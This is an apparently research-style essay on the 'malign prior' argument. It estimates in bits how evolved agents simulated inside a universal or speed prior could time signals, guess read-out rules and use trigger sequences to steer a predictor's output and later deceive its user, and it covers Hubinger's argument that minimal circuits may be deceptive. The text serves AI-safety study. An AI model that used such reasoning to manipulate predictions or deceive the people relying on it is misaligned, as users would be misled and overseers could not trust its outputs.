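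The agents can reduce the penalty by making many starting ticks work. Suppose the user's data are a megabyte long, or eight million bits, and the agents send them through the cell over and over at one bit per tick. A copy then begins about once every eight million ticks. A program that starts at one particular tick has a tiny weight, but there is a program for every tick, and the prior adds up the weights of every program that prints the data. The combined loss is log2(8,000,000), or about 23 bits, instead of 136. This works only if the agents control the cell for most of the period that the possible starting ticks cover.

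### Large numbers with short descriptions

A late starting moment can have a short description. If the agents are ready at some tick near 10^41, the next power of two is 2^137, or about 1.74 × 10^41. A program that starts reading at that tick needs only the exponent, 137, which takes 8 bits, and an instruction to raise two to that power. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the total is 28 bits, instead of the 136 needed to specify an arbitrary tick. Saving 108 bits makes the program's weight about 3 × 10^32 times as large. The program has to run for up to twice as long, but running time doesn't affect its weight in the universal prior.

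For longer runs the saving is even greater:

| Ticks before the agents are ready | Bits for an arbitrary tick | Next power of two | Bits for its exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^41 | 136 | 2^137 | 8 |
| 10^81 | 269 | 2^270 | 9 |
| 10^120 | 399 | 2^399 | 9 |
| 10^1041 | 3,458 | 2^3459 | 12 |

The last row uses the expected computation in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, where intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000. Its exponent takes only four more bits to write than the one in the first row.

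Xu therefore argues that starting at a large number is not much more complicated than starting at 0. Xu would choose whatever large number is easiest to specify, and mentions the busy beaver numbers. The busy beaver number for n states is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can run before it halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number for five states is 47,176,870. The proof settles whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and was written in Coq, software that checks every step. Specifying this number by describing its five-state machine doesn't save any bits, because the description takes about 45 bits and the number takes only 26 to write out.

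With six states the saving is enormous. A six-state machine takes only about 56 bits to specify, but the 2022 record for the lower limit on how long one can run before halting was a tower of fifteen 10s, each the exponent of the one below it. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one contributor to the search proved a new lower limit in June 2025 and broke the record again nine days later.

Agents would have trouble preparing for a moment that late. *The New Lower Bound on Busy Beaver of 6* (2025) notes that busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function, so agents have no general method for calculating them. Their world would probably also have stopped supporting life long before then. Agents could more easily prepare for moments whose tick numbers are powers of two. Only 262 powers of two lie between 10^41 and 10^120, so agents who know the age of their universe in ticks could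 prepare for every one. There are also only about a million descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so the list of moments with such short descriptions stays manageable however long the universe lasts.

The agents don't need to know the exact tick if the program reads slowly. If it prints the cell's state once every billion ticks, they can hold each state for the full billion ticks, and an error of a few million ticks will rarely matter. Xu's rule reads a cell every N ticks for some large N, so N sets both the delay before the first bit and the gap between bits. With N = 2^137, printing a megabyte would take about 1.4 × 10^48 ticks, and the agents would have to keep control of the cell for 14 million times as long as they took to evolve. A shorter gap would need a second number, but that number could also be a power of two.

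Demski's difficulty therefore rules out most late moments, but the agents need only a few. The difficulty is still serious if something prevents them from acting at the moments that are easy to specify.

### Waiting for a signal

A program can also work without specifying a starting time. In a discussion of Christiano's argument, one reader proposed that the program check a particular place and start printing once a certain trigger sequence appears there. The agents could then take as long as they liked. Christiano has suggested a similar rule that prints bits only under conditions that never occur naturally, such as those in an extremely high-energy experiment.

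The trigger must not appear by accident before the agents are ready. If the cell changes as unpredictably as a tossed coin, a typical sequence of m bits appears about once every 2^m ticks, so in a run of 10^41 ticks the trigger has to be longer than 136 bits. Writing out an arbitrary sequence of that length would take as many bits as specifying an arbitrary starting moment, so the trigger also has to be easy to describe.

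Two hundred 1s in a row would be an unreliable trigger, because a motionless block of live cells in the Game of Life produces an endless run of 1s. Such a run would have a chance of less than 10^-19 of appearing in 10^41 random ticks, but the Game of Life isn't random. A better trigger might be a cell that is alive on the prime-numbered ticks of a long series and dead on all the others, since it is hard to see what other than an agent would cause that. Testing for primes takes extra instructions, though presumably far fewer than defining intelligent life.

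The agents would have to guess the trigger, but they could try many. About a billion triggers have descriptions shorter than 30 bits. Sending a megabyte after each one, at one bit per tick, would take about 10^16 ticks, a tiny fraction of the time the agents took to evolve.

### The intended program has to find the camera

Christiano's reply, according to Xu, is that the intended program needs a read-out rule too. If the user's data come from a camera, a program that simulates the user's universe from the beginning has to skip billions of years and then find that camera. Late starting times and awkward locations lengthen both programs, so only the difference in length affects their relative weights. The agents may even have an advantage on timing, because they can wait for a moment that is easy to specify, whereas the user probably switched on the camera at an arbitrary one.

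Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argued that a theory of the universe can't predict what an observer will see unless it includes the observer's location. He therefore compares theories by the combined length of their starting conditions, their laws and the observer's location. His most extreme example is the string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another. A very short program prints this string, and if our universe has a finite description, that description appears somewhere in it. But giving the description's position takes about as many bits as writing the description out.

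Within our universe the pointer can be much shorter. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so a program that lists them in order of formation needs 75 bits to pick out the Sun. It needs 3 more to pick out the Earth from eight planets and 33 to pick out one person from seven billion, for a total of 111. This total excludes the instructions for recognising stars, planets and people, and the further 59 bits needed to pick out one second since the Big Bang. A program that used coordinates wouldn't need those instructions, but it would need about 807 bits to specify one Planck-sized cell at one Planck-time step.

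### Comparing the descriptions term by term

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the comparison explicit in a comment that Wyeth quotes. Dai assumed that the user's universe and the agents' universe are deterministic and have the same laws, but may start differently. The agents have colonised their universe and run a trillion simulations of the user's world. Dai imagines these as full-scale physical reconstructions with hidden nanobots that can interfere at crucial moments. The two descriptions have lengths of

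real planet: K(laws) + K(user's start) + K(pointer to the planet)

reconstruction: K(laws) + K(agents' start) + K(pointer to the reconstruction)

where K is the length of the shortest description, and each start is described with the laws already given.

The laws cancel by assumption, and Dai doesn't expect the agents' starting conditions to be significantly more complicated than the user's. The reconstructions and nanobots need no description of their own because the laws eventually produce them, and neither sum includes running time. The only other terms are the pointers, which Dai also expects to have similar lengths. If so, each reconstruction has about as much weight as the real planet, and a trillion of them together would far outweigh it, with an advantage of log2(10^12), or about 40 bits. Dai also has to assume that civilisations like the user's fairly often become civilisations like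 the agents'.

A reply published with Wyeth's post denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies the weight by a trillion. Whether it does depends on the kind of pointer. If the pointer is a set of coordinates, a trillion reconstructions mean a trillion sets of coordinates that work, and the 40-bit gain is real. But the pointer might instead be a general description of a reconstruction plus a number identifying which one. Numbering a trillion items takes about 40 bits, which cancels the gain. A single reconstruction would need no number and would have about as much weight as all trillion together.

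If the two universes have different laws, the agents' program has to specify the laws of the agents' universe and also single out the user's universe from the others that the agents simulate. But it can use a shorter pointer within the user's universe, because agents who care only about decision makers ignore stars and dust clouds. For Wyeth, the question is whether the agents' laws are more complicated than a pointer to the user's planet.

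The available guesses disagree on whether the agents would save more bits than their world and its read-out rule need. Christiano suggested, as an illustration, that if only one string in 10^15 is important enough to influence, the agents save about 50 bits by ignoring the rest. This is more than the 13 to 33 bits he expects a life-supporting world to need, although those figures leave out the read-out rule. Xu's guess of 128 bits includes a read-out rule, and is more than the agents would save even if they saved all 111 bits of Hutter's pointer.

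### What agents can know about the output

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, objected that the agents could never find out which events the program reads. The machine simulates their universe on its work tapes, where it does its calculations. It can write on its output tape but can't read it, so nothing on that tape affects the agents' world. The agents could learn all of their physics and still have no evidence about what makes the machine print a 0 or a 1.

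Cohen gave the example of a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape. With two symbols, there are 80 combinations of state and symbols, and in each the machine prints 0, 1 or nothing. That leaves 3^80, or about 1.5 × 10^38, possible output rules even for agents who know everything else about the machine. For every rule that prints 1 in a given situation, an equally likely rule prints 0. If the agents believe that somebody is still running their universe to make predictions, they can infer that its output has matched the data so far, but Cohen thought this would give them a reason to leave everything as it was.

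Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know which machine they are in. Many machines contain the same agents and differ only in what they print, so the agents influence all of them at once. Suppose the user's data so far are 0110 and the agents want the next bit to be 1. They send 01101 as flashes of light, with one colour for 0 and another for 1. A rule that reads the colours as intended prints 01101, and one that reverses them prints 10010, which the data rule out because its first bit is wrong. Neither rule prints 01100, which the agents want to avoid. Cohen then conceded that agents could have some influence, though he still expected it to be very imprecise.

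Christiano also thought that the agents could do much better than guess at random. They could work out which read-out rules are simplest to add to their physics and prepare for many of them, for instance by copying the data to a huge number of places or writing it in star-sized clumps of matter. In the Game of Life, they could pass the data through a single cell near the starting pattern. The intended program has to read something much more awkward, such as magnetised spots on a moving hard drive, each made of a great many cells. Christiano illustrated the difference with 1,000 bits for the camera's rule and 600 for a rule that reads the highest-energy events in the universe, but he didn't derive either figure. He acknowledged that the camera comes earlier in history, when there are fewer interesting structures to choose from, but he thought this advantage was small.

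Cohen had another argument, which doesn't depend on the camera. A program could search simulated worlds for data that somebody uses to make important decisions and print those data directly, without relying on agents who might later deceive the user. He guessed that the search would take 30 bits. For the agents, he guessed 18 bits for their evolution, 18 for a machine that prints nothing before they evolve, 40 for a good guess about the output, 15 for a decision to imitate important data and 5 for the eventual deception. That makes 96 bits, so the direct search would have about 7 × 10^19 times the agents' weight.

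Christiano answered that the last two items imply that only one civilisation in a million tries to influence the prior, which he found surprisingly low. He also proposed a different program for comparison, which scans many worlds for a pattern that agents can create, much like a trigger sequence. He thought this would be simpler than scanning for important decisions. Cohen agreed that it would save the agents a significant number of bits, but his first impression was that the two scans would differ by only 8 to 15 bits.

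Christiano is right that agents can influence an output they can't observe, because their wrong guesses reduce their weight but don't help the opposite prediction. How much weight they keep is less clear. Cohen's range for the good guess about the output is 18 to 150 bits, so a difference of 8 to 15 bits is well within the uncertainty. Nobody has written out either scan as a program, and the dispute is unlikely to be settled until somebody does.

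### When intelligence is rare

Guessing the read-out rule doesn't help agents who can't reach the place it reads. Xu notes that most of the universe is already beyond the reach of any signal from humanity. If intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^20 and never leaves that planet, a rule that reads an arbitrary planet has a 1 in 10^20 chance of finding agents there, a loss of 66 bits. If intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000, the loss is 3,322 bits, however long the program runs after life has had time to evolve.

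Agents who can travel may avoid most of this loss. Nothing in the Game of Life moves faster than one cell per tick, so a small starting pattern can spread at most 10^41 cells in any direction in 10^41 ticks. Agents who evolve at the edge would need at least another 10^41 ticks to get back to the starting cells, which Xu considers among the simplest to read. They would miss a reading that starts at tick 2^137 but could be in time for one at 2^138, which takes no more bits to specify because both exponents fit in 8 bits. Waiting doesn't always help, though, because in a universe like ours, where expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. In a small world, debris or rival agents might also block the way.

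Separate worlds are a greater obstacle than distance. A program can run all 2^64 starting patterns of an eight-by-eight square, each as a separate world, instead of containing the right one. If only one pattern leads to intelligence, a rule that reads one particular world needs 64 bits to select it. Specifying the pattern directly would also take 64 bits, so the search saves no bits and makes the run vastly longer.

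A trigger sequence would avoid the need to select a world. The program could check each world in turn and print only from the first one where the trigger appears, so agents could mark the right place by producing the trigger. With 2^64 worlds of 10^41 ticks each, there are about 2^200 opportunities for the trigger to appear by accident. If the cells behaved randomly, a trigger 300 ticks long would have only about a 2^(-100) chance of doing so anywhere. But in a world with simple laws, some natural process might produce the trigger first, and the program would then print from a world without any agents.

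## Weighing the program when running time is charged

A program that checks 2^64 worlds for a trigger is hardly longer than one that checks a single world, so the universal prior gives them almost the same weight. A speed prior gives the long search much less, because it counts running time as well as length. Leonid Levin's Kt complexity combines the two in a single number:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log2 t(p, x) among the programs p that print x,

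where t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to print x. Suppose only two programs print a string. One has 100 bits and takes 2^50 steps, and the other has 120 bits and takes 2^10. Their sums are 150 and 130, so the string's Kt complexity is 130, even though its shortest program has only 100 bits.

### Two speed priors

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, turn this measure into a prior by dividing each program's weight by its running time:

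S(x) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)) / t(p, x), with the sum over all programs p that print an output beginning with x.

Dividing by t is the same as multiplying by 2^(-log2 t), so each term equals 2^(-(ℓ + log2 t)). A program therefore has the weight that the universal prior would give to a program log2 t bits longer. Doubling the running time reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber defined the original speed prior in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). It can be described as a random procedure that starts by tossing a coin until it lands heads. The number of tosses, i, sets a budget of 2^i steps for a universal machine. Another coin toss determines each program bit the machine reads, and each bit read halves the budget. A string's probability is the chance that the machine's output begins with it.

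An ℓ-bit program that needs t steps can finish only if the first budget is about 2^ℓ × t, which has probability about 2^(-ℓ)/t. The later tosses must also produce that program's bits, which has probability 2^(-ℓ). The product is 2^(-2ℓ)/t, which Filan and colleagues prove is correct up to a constant factor.

Schmidhuber's prior thus counts length twice and time once, so it favours short, slow programs more than Filan and colleagues' version does. Xu guesses that a life-bearing program is 128 bits long. If it runs for 10^41 steps, its running time adds 136 bits. Its rival is 228 bits long and takes almost no time to run. Under Filan and colleagues' version, the effective lengths are 264 bits for the life-bearing program and 228 for the rival, so the rival is ahead by 36 bits. Under Schmidhuber's, they are 392 and 456, so the life-bearing program is ahead by 64 bits.

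### Schmidhuber's reason for the charge

Schmidhuber postulated that the total probability of all strings that take more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. His reason, given in *The New AI* (2003), was that if a machine generates the data, it probably has limited computing resources.

In the earlier work, Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe by the fastest general method, which works in phases. In phase i, each program of ℓ ≤ i bits runs for 2^(i-ℓ) steps, so each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't tell which phase they are in. Schmidhuber assumes that a programmer is less likely to run a search the more computation it needs, and makes each further phase half as likely as the last.

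Schmidhuber uses this to calculate that the chance of our universe lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far is at most 2^(-n), unless its early states were unusually hard to compute. For 1,024 times as long, the chance is less than one in a thousand. He also predicts that events which look random, such as the decay of a neutron, follow a hidden pattern that a short, fast program could generate. He had no evidence of such a pattern, but thought perhaps nobody had looked for one systematically.

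This argument, when applied to our universe, depends on a programmer for whom there is no evidence. A practical argument for charging for running time is stronger. Nobody can compute the universal prior, but a computer with enough time can approximate either speed prior to any desired accuracy.

The version by Filan and colleagues satisfies a form of the postulate, since strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. By the same reasoning, all the programs that take more than 10^41 steps to print a given string add at most 10^-41 to its probability, however many of them there are. The universal prior has no such limit. But even with the limit, these slow programs could still account for most of the probability of a long and complicated record, because every program that can print it may have a weight far below 10^-41.

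### From operations to bits

The earlier estimates of evolution's computation convert as follows, if we count one step for each operation:

| Estimate | Steps | Bits added | Bits added if the machine needs t^2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 10^41 | 136 | 272 |
| Landauer bound for the Earth | 10^45 | 149 | 299 |
| Molecular simulation | 10^60 | 199 | 399 |
| Whole Earth in femtosecond steps | 10^81 | 269 | 538 |
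| Observable universe | 10^120 | 399 | 797 |
| Grid of Planck-sized cells | 10^243 | 807 | 1,614 |

If a Turing machine takes 1,000 steps for each operation, every figure in the third column rises by only ten bits. Even the difference between the first and last estimates, 671 bits, is smaller than the 720-bit difference between Xu's shortest and longest versions of the Game of Life.

The choice of machine matters much more than errors in the estimates. In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett (1994) describes a machine that needs t^2 + 4t + 23 steps to do what another does in t steps. When t is 10^41, the terms other than t^2 are negligible, and since log2(t^2) = 2 × log2 t, the charge doubles. Schmidhuber recommends a machine with several work tapes to avoid this kind of slowdown.

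A parallel machine that updated every Planck-sized cell in the grid at once would run the universe's history in about 8 × 10^60 ticks. Counting ticks instead of cell updates would reduce the charge from 807 bits to about 202.

Failed planets can add far more to the penalty for running time. Running 10^20 planets one after another adds 66 bits, but running 10^1000 adds about 3,322. With Cotra's total for each planet, the penalty in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case is 3,458 bits. If the agents also can't leave their planet, the read-out rule needs another 3,322 bits to find them. Hard evolution lowers the program's weight both because the program runs longer and because the agents are harder to find.

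A program that searches 2^64 starting patterns for a trigger saves the 64 bits needed to write out the right one. Charging for running time can also remove this advantage. Under the prior of Filan and colleagues, the search adds 64 bits for time, so it saves nothing overall. Under Schmidhuber's prior, writing out the pattern adds 128 bits and searching for it adds 64, so the search still saves 64 bits.

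### How the charge affects rival programs

The intended program may also be slow. If it simulates our universe from the beginning with 10^120 operations, its charge for running time is 399 bits. A life-bearing program whose agents appear after 10^41 steps in a simpler universe is charged only 136 bits, provided that the agents then find a quick way to predict the user's data. Its charge would then be 263 bits lower than the intended program's.

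The agents may instead have to simulate our whole universe inside theirs. The life-bearing program then takes longer than the intended one, but the penalty depends only on the ratio of their running times. If simulating a universe inside another takes 1,000 times as many steps as simulating it directly, the life-bearing program incurs a penalty of about ten bits. It would make this up if its read-out rule were ten bits shorter than the intended program's.

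A fast approximate model is a more serious rival. It might combine facts about language with facts about the person typing, instead of simulating the universe. Suppose it takes 10^25 steps, which a supercomputer running at 10^18 FLOP/s could do in about four months if each step were one FLOP. Its charge is 83 bits, which is 53 less than for a run of 10^41 steps and 316 less than for 10^120.

The fast model therefore outweighs the life-bearing program only if its description is at most 53 to 316 bits longer. Even 316 bits is only about 40 characters of text, and a list of 10,000 common words would take many thousands of characters. A model could start without the list and learn the words from the data, but it would make worse predictions until then, and those losses also count against it.

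Because the fast model is only approximate, its errors can keep reducing its weight for as long as the data continue, whereas the life-bearing program loses weight for its long evolution only once. If the fast model loses 0.01 bits more than the life-bearing program on each bit of data, it uses up a 316-bit advantage after 31,600 bits, or about four kilobytes.

A fast model outweighs a life-bearing program if it saves more bits in running time than it loses through its longer description and poorer predictions. If the life-bearing program can reproduce the data from a much shorter description, a charge of a few hundred bits is unlikely to change the result. The charge would matter more if the two descriptions were nearly the same length. Nobody has written either program, so their lengths are unknown.

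### Objects that only long runs produce

Bennett studied objects that have short descriptions but take a long time to produce from them. His measure, logical depth, is roughly the number of steps in an object's most plausible history. A string x is t deep with b bits of confidence if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^(-b),

where P(x) is the chance that a universal machine with a random program prints x and halts, and P_t(x) is the chance that it does so within t steps. With b = 20, fewer than one in a million of the random runs that produce x, weighted by probability, finish within t steps.

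A million 0s are shallow, because a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are also shallow, because no program for them is much shorter than one that copies them out, and copying is quick. The second million digits of pi may be deep, since the only known short programs for them first calculate the earlier digits, but nobody has proved that they are deep. Antunes, Souto and Vitanyi (2017) express a string's depth as the shortest time in which a program can print it, counting only programs that can't be shortened by more than b bits.

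Bennett argues that a fossil is deep because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution. A rock may be shallow even if it is older, because a computer could quickly simulate its uneventful history. He also describes a "slow growth law", by which a quick process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one. If evolved agents are deep, no short program can produce them quickly, even by taking a shortcut through their history.

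The user's data may also have no program that is both short and fast, because what a person types depends on language, memories and habits that are products of a long history.

Depth can also be used to work out when the charge for running time matters. Suppose the shortest program for a record has 1,000 bits and takes 10^120 steps, and the best program that finishes within 10^41 steps has 2,000 bits. The slow program is 1,000 bits shorter and its charge for time is 263 bits higher, so it is still ahead by almost 740 bits. The faster program would come out ahead only if the slow one were less than 263 bits shorter.

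*On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (2013) proves that the running time of the shortest programs can grow faster than any computable function, though not as fast as the busy beaver numbers. The logarithm of that running time can also grow faster than any computable function. For some strings, then, the shortest program's saving in length can't make up for its running time, and a speed prior must favor a longer program.

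Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, study how often running programs for longer reveals a much shorter description of a string. They track the length of the shortest program that prints the string within r steps. As r increases, this length stays level for long periods and sometimes drops. They prove that the chance of another drop falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Experiments with three simple computing systems, including the programming language Brainfuck, support the trend.

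For a typical string, a long period without progress is evidence that no large drop is coming. A life-bearing program would be an exception, since it would cause a large drop after an extremely long period without progress. The result suggests that strings with such late drops are rare, but a person's typing isn't a typical string. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also find that late drops are more likely under a prior that favours strings with short programs than under one they call the Length Prior.

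### What a speed prior can learn

Filan and colleagues show that a predictor using their prior, which penalises slow programs, still learns any sequence that a program can print in polynomial time. This means that the time to print n bits grows no faster than some fixed power of n. On such a sequence, the predictor's number of errors grows at most like log n, whereas a predictor using the universal prior makes no more than a fixed number of errors, however long the sequence.

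The logarithm comes from the charge for time. Suppose a 128-bit program takes n^3 steps to print n bits. For a megabyte of data, its effective length is

128 + 3 × log2(8,000,000) ≈ 197 bits.

Each bit allows at most one error, as under the universal prior, so the predictor makes at most 197 errors, instead of 128, in eight million predictions.

This guarantee also covers life-bearing programs. A program can run in polynomial time however long it takes to start, because the restriction applies only to how its running time grows with the data. A 128-bit program that runs for 10^41 steps before its first bit, and then prints one bit per step, has an effective length of 264 bits for any record of realistic size. If it were the true source of the data, the predictor would predict correctly after at most 264 errors. Speed priors therefore lower the prior probability of slow evolution but don't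 exclude it.

Filan and colleagues prove that the extra errors on random sources grow no faster than about √(n log n) if a computer can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. They could not prove the same for Schmidhuber's version. It counts program length twice, which squares the small probability of a random string, so the usual proof gives no useful limit. They suspect, but have not proved, that the result is false for his prior.

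Schmidhuber's prior has the advantage when it comes to computing the probabilities:

| | Schmidhuber's prior | Filan and colleagues' prior |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate the probability of any string | Exponential in its length | Doubly exponential in its length |
| Time when a polynomial-time program generates the data | Polynomial | Exponential |

To approximate either prior, a computer can run the phases of Schmidhuber's general method and add up the weights it finds. After k phases, the missing weight is at most 2^(-k) for Schmidhuber's prior and, by a bound that Filan and colleagues prove, at most 2/(k + 1) for theirs. To estimate a probability of 2^(-20) to within one part in 128, Schmidhuber's prior takes 28 phases, or about 14 billion steps. The other prior takes about 268 million phases, and each phase is roughly twice as long as the last.

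Neither prior is computable in polynomial time for every string. If one were, Putnam's argument would give a polynomial-time sequence that this prior always predicted wrongly, but the prior is guaranteed to make few errors on such sequences.

### Does the charge remove the agents?

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu suggests that a speed prior might weaken evolved agents. They have to gain control of their universe, understand its laws, simulate other universes and work out how to manipulate the prior before they can influence anyone, while programs without agents could make predictions much sooner. But Xu adds that a universe whose agents act very quickly might still dominate.

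The number of stages matters little because the charge is logarithmic in running time. If evolution takes 10^41 steps and four later stages each take as long, the total is five times as large, which adds only 2.3 bits. A later stage matters only if it takes far longer than evolution, as a complete simulation of our universe might.

Cohen and Christiano debated the same remedy when discussing Cohen's design for an AI agent. The agent would predict with the most probable model of its surroundings, and its prior would penalise models for computation. Cohen thought the penalty would be devastating for hidden agents, because life would first have to evolve in a simulated world and then run its prediction method on a computer built there, while a rival model could run the same method directly. He was 75 per cent confident that evolving life would cause an extreme slowdown, and 97 per cent confident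 that the extra layer of simulation would at least double the running time. However, doubling the running time adds only one bit to a logarithmic penalty.

Christiano replied that the agents might avoid the second slowdown if their physics contained something like a programming bug that let them run code directly on the underlying machine. He accepted that this would work only on some universal machines, and that Cohen's prior would probably rule out an alien civilisation because simulating one takes so much computation. But he expected that the prior would not rule out simpler reasoners. Wei Dai suggested that the most probable model might contain an artificial intelligence written directly into the program, with no evolution.

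They disagreed mainly about how a fast model gets into the prior. Suppose the laws of physics take n bits to describe and a good, fast approximation takes N bits, which is much more. A program that contains the approximation needs N bits. Christiano argued that agents need only about n bits, because they can discover the laws and then invent the approximation by reasoning. If n is 1,000 and N is 100,000, the agents save about 99,000 bits, far more than a charge of a few hundred bits could offset.

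Cohen answered that the prior also contains programs that search for good approximations without having goals. He thought doing science should take fewer bits to describe than doing science and later deceiving someone. Christiano asked for an example of a search method that was neither slower nor longer than a reasoner with goals. Cohen suggested that powerful heuristic searches have short descriptions, but he had no particular algorithm in mind.

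Christiano's argument is convincing against a logarithmic penalty on running time, as long as the agents can do their research in a reasonable time. It doesn't show that the best researcher would have goals of its own. Cohen needs a short, fast search method without such goals, and nobody in the exchange provided one.

A steeper penalty on running time could avoid the problem. If every million steps added one bit, 10^41 steps would add 10^35 bits, more than any shorter description could save. Christiano thought that the only good arguments for safety applied to the extreme case of a prior that ignores length and counts only time, because even reasoning then takes too much time. The penalty needed depends on how hard the user's physics is to compute.

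Such a charge also eliminates accurate models. At one bit per million steps, even the fast model that takes 10^25 steps would be charged 10^19 bits. Dai therefore asked whether any setting of the charge would make Cohen's agent both safe and useful. Cohen proposed starting with a high charge and lowering it gradually. Dai pointed out that designers who didn't know how wide the safe range was could pass through it without noticing.

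Dai also noticed that Cohen's penalty stayed fixed while the advantage of accurate predictions kept growing, so the agent would eventually adopt the most accurate model whatever the penalty. Cohen replied that speed had to outweigh length, not accuracy, so that a harmful model would lose to a harmless one that predicted equally well. This is the right comparison, but it again requires the harmless model not to be too much longer. Cohen later replaced the prior, and the version published in 2020 relies on an assumption about the memory models need.

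Evan Hubinger, another AI alignment researcher, doubts that fast programs are safe even without evolved life. A strong preference for speed might seem to favour honest programs, because a deceptive one has to spend time checking whether anyone is still testing it. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), he considers the smallest circuit that performs a task, as a stand-in for the fastest program. If the task is varied enough, such as classifying any set of images from examples, the smallest circuit may have to learn, by searching for a model that fits the examples and then running it.

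The fastest search may not find the fastest model, because looking for a faster one takes time. The search might therefore return a slower model that contains harmful optimisation. Hubinger shows that if this happens on one task in a collection, the smallest circuit for a single task combining them all is sometimes deceptive.

One reader asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could just store the answers. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of problems, while a learning method doesn't. For example, a method that repeatedly moves downhill is hard to improve on for finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The reader agreed that a table would fail with unlimited inputs, but still expected well-chosen rules to be faster than learning. Another reader observed that the proof would work for any property in place of deception. The proof therefore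 shows that harmful behaviour in one part of a collection carries over to the combined task, but it assumes that one part is harmful.

In 2022, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* disagreed with Hubinger about speed priors, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* listed claims on both sides. One claim is that deception requires extra thinking on top of the task, so a steep enough penalty on running time might eliminate it. The opposing claim is that a large and varied set of tasks favours programs that learn, whether the prior rewards speed or simplicity. Hubinger has since written that he no longer expects a penalty on circuit size to remove deception, and that he is more optimistic about experiments than about theory.

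His argument doesn't prove that fast programs are harmful, but it shows that removing evolved life would not be enough to make a prior safe. In a review published with Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy makes the broader objection that any powerful predictor has to favour simple explanations, so the danger extends to speed priors. In her view, the predictor could reason about which simple universes contain agents who would simulate it, and conclude that it is probably in one of their simulations, without running the agents' universe step by step.

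## What changes when the predictor has limited computing power

A predictor that approximates the universal prior in the standard way has to try programs and run each one until it prints something. Neither the search nor the running time lowers a program's weight in the prior. If the life-bearing program is 128 bits long, which is Xu's central guess, and runs for Cotra's figure of 10^41 steps, no supercomputer could come close to completing the run, even if it were given the program. Finding the program by search would take far longer than running it.

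### Searching through every program

The standard general method is Levin search. As Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, it runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(-ℓ) of the computer's time. A ten-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, so it finishes after 1,024 times as long as it would need alone. In general,

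search time ≤ 2^ℓ × (running time + time to check the answer).

Levin search has to check each program's output because a program can print anything. It therefore suits problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. A predictor can check whether a program's output begins with the data so far, but it can't check the rest of the output until more data arrives.

For the life-bearing program, the search takes about

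2^128 × 10^41 ≈ 3 × 10^79 steps.

The base-2 logarithm of this number is 264, which is the program's length plus the charge that a speed prior makes for its running time. Other guesses at the length give very different totals for the same run of 10^41 steps:

| Guess | Length in bits | Steps to find and run the program |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, two states and two symbols | 13 | 8 × 10^44 |
| Christiano, four states and two symbols | 33 | 9 × 10^50 |
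| Xu, low end | 80 | 10^65 |
| Xu, central guess | 128 | 3 × 10^79 |
| Xu, high end | 8,000 | 2 × 10^2449 |

Quantum mechanics alone does not forbid a search of 3 × 10^79 steps. Lloyd calculated that all the matter in the observable universe could have performed at most 10^120 operations so far. By the theorem he used, a computer that put the entire energy of one kilogram of matter into computation could change state about 5 × 10^50 times per second and would finish the search in 2 × 10^21 years. Energy is a tighter constraint. If each step erased one bit at 3 K, the search would need about 10^57 joules, as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in 2.5 × 10^32 years. A computer that erased nothing could in principle avoid this energy use, but nobody on Earth could come close to carrying out the search.

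Hutter's own algorithm avoids multiplying the running time by 2^ℓ. It spends a tenth of its time searching proofs for programs that provably solve the problem, another tenth calculating how long those programs will take, and the rest running the fastest one found so far. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest provably correct program, plus extra terms. But those terms grow exponentially with the length of the proof, and finding a 1,000-bit proof can take more than 10^300 steps. The method also needs an exact specification of the problem, and nobody can specify "what this person will type next" well enough to prove a program correct.

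A general search can also find a better search. Hutter discusses a crude variant that gives every second step to the first program on a list, every second remaining step to the next, and so on. Programs far down the list get a tiny share of the steps, but a better-organised search is itself a program on the list, so the crude search eventually runs it and is slower than it by only a constant factor. Similarly, a predictor that searches for a model of its data may find a program that does its own learning.

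### Fixed limits on length and time

A simpler way to make the universal prior computable is to ignore every program that is too long or too slow. One reader proposed this in the discussion under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The predictor gives equal weight to all programs of N bits that run for at most T steps. Short programs still have an advantage, because a program of ℓ bits can be followed by any N - ℓ unused bits. It therefore appears 2^(N-ℓ) times among the 2^N candidates, a share of 2^(-ℓ).

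With the step limit T set to 10^30, a life-bearing program that needs 10^41 steps has no weight, whereas a speed prior would only have penalized it by 136 bits. But the limit also excludes a simulation of our own universe from its beginning, which takes up to 10^120 operations. Another reader made this point, calling our universe "insanely compute inefficient". Raising the limit doesn't help, because any limit high enough to admit that simulation also admits a program that evolves life in 10^41 steps.

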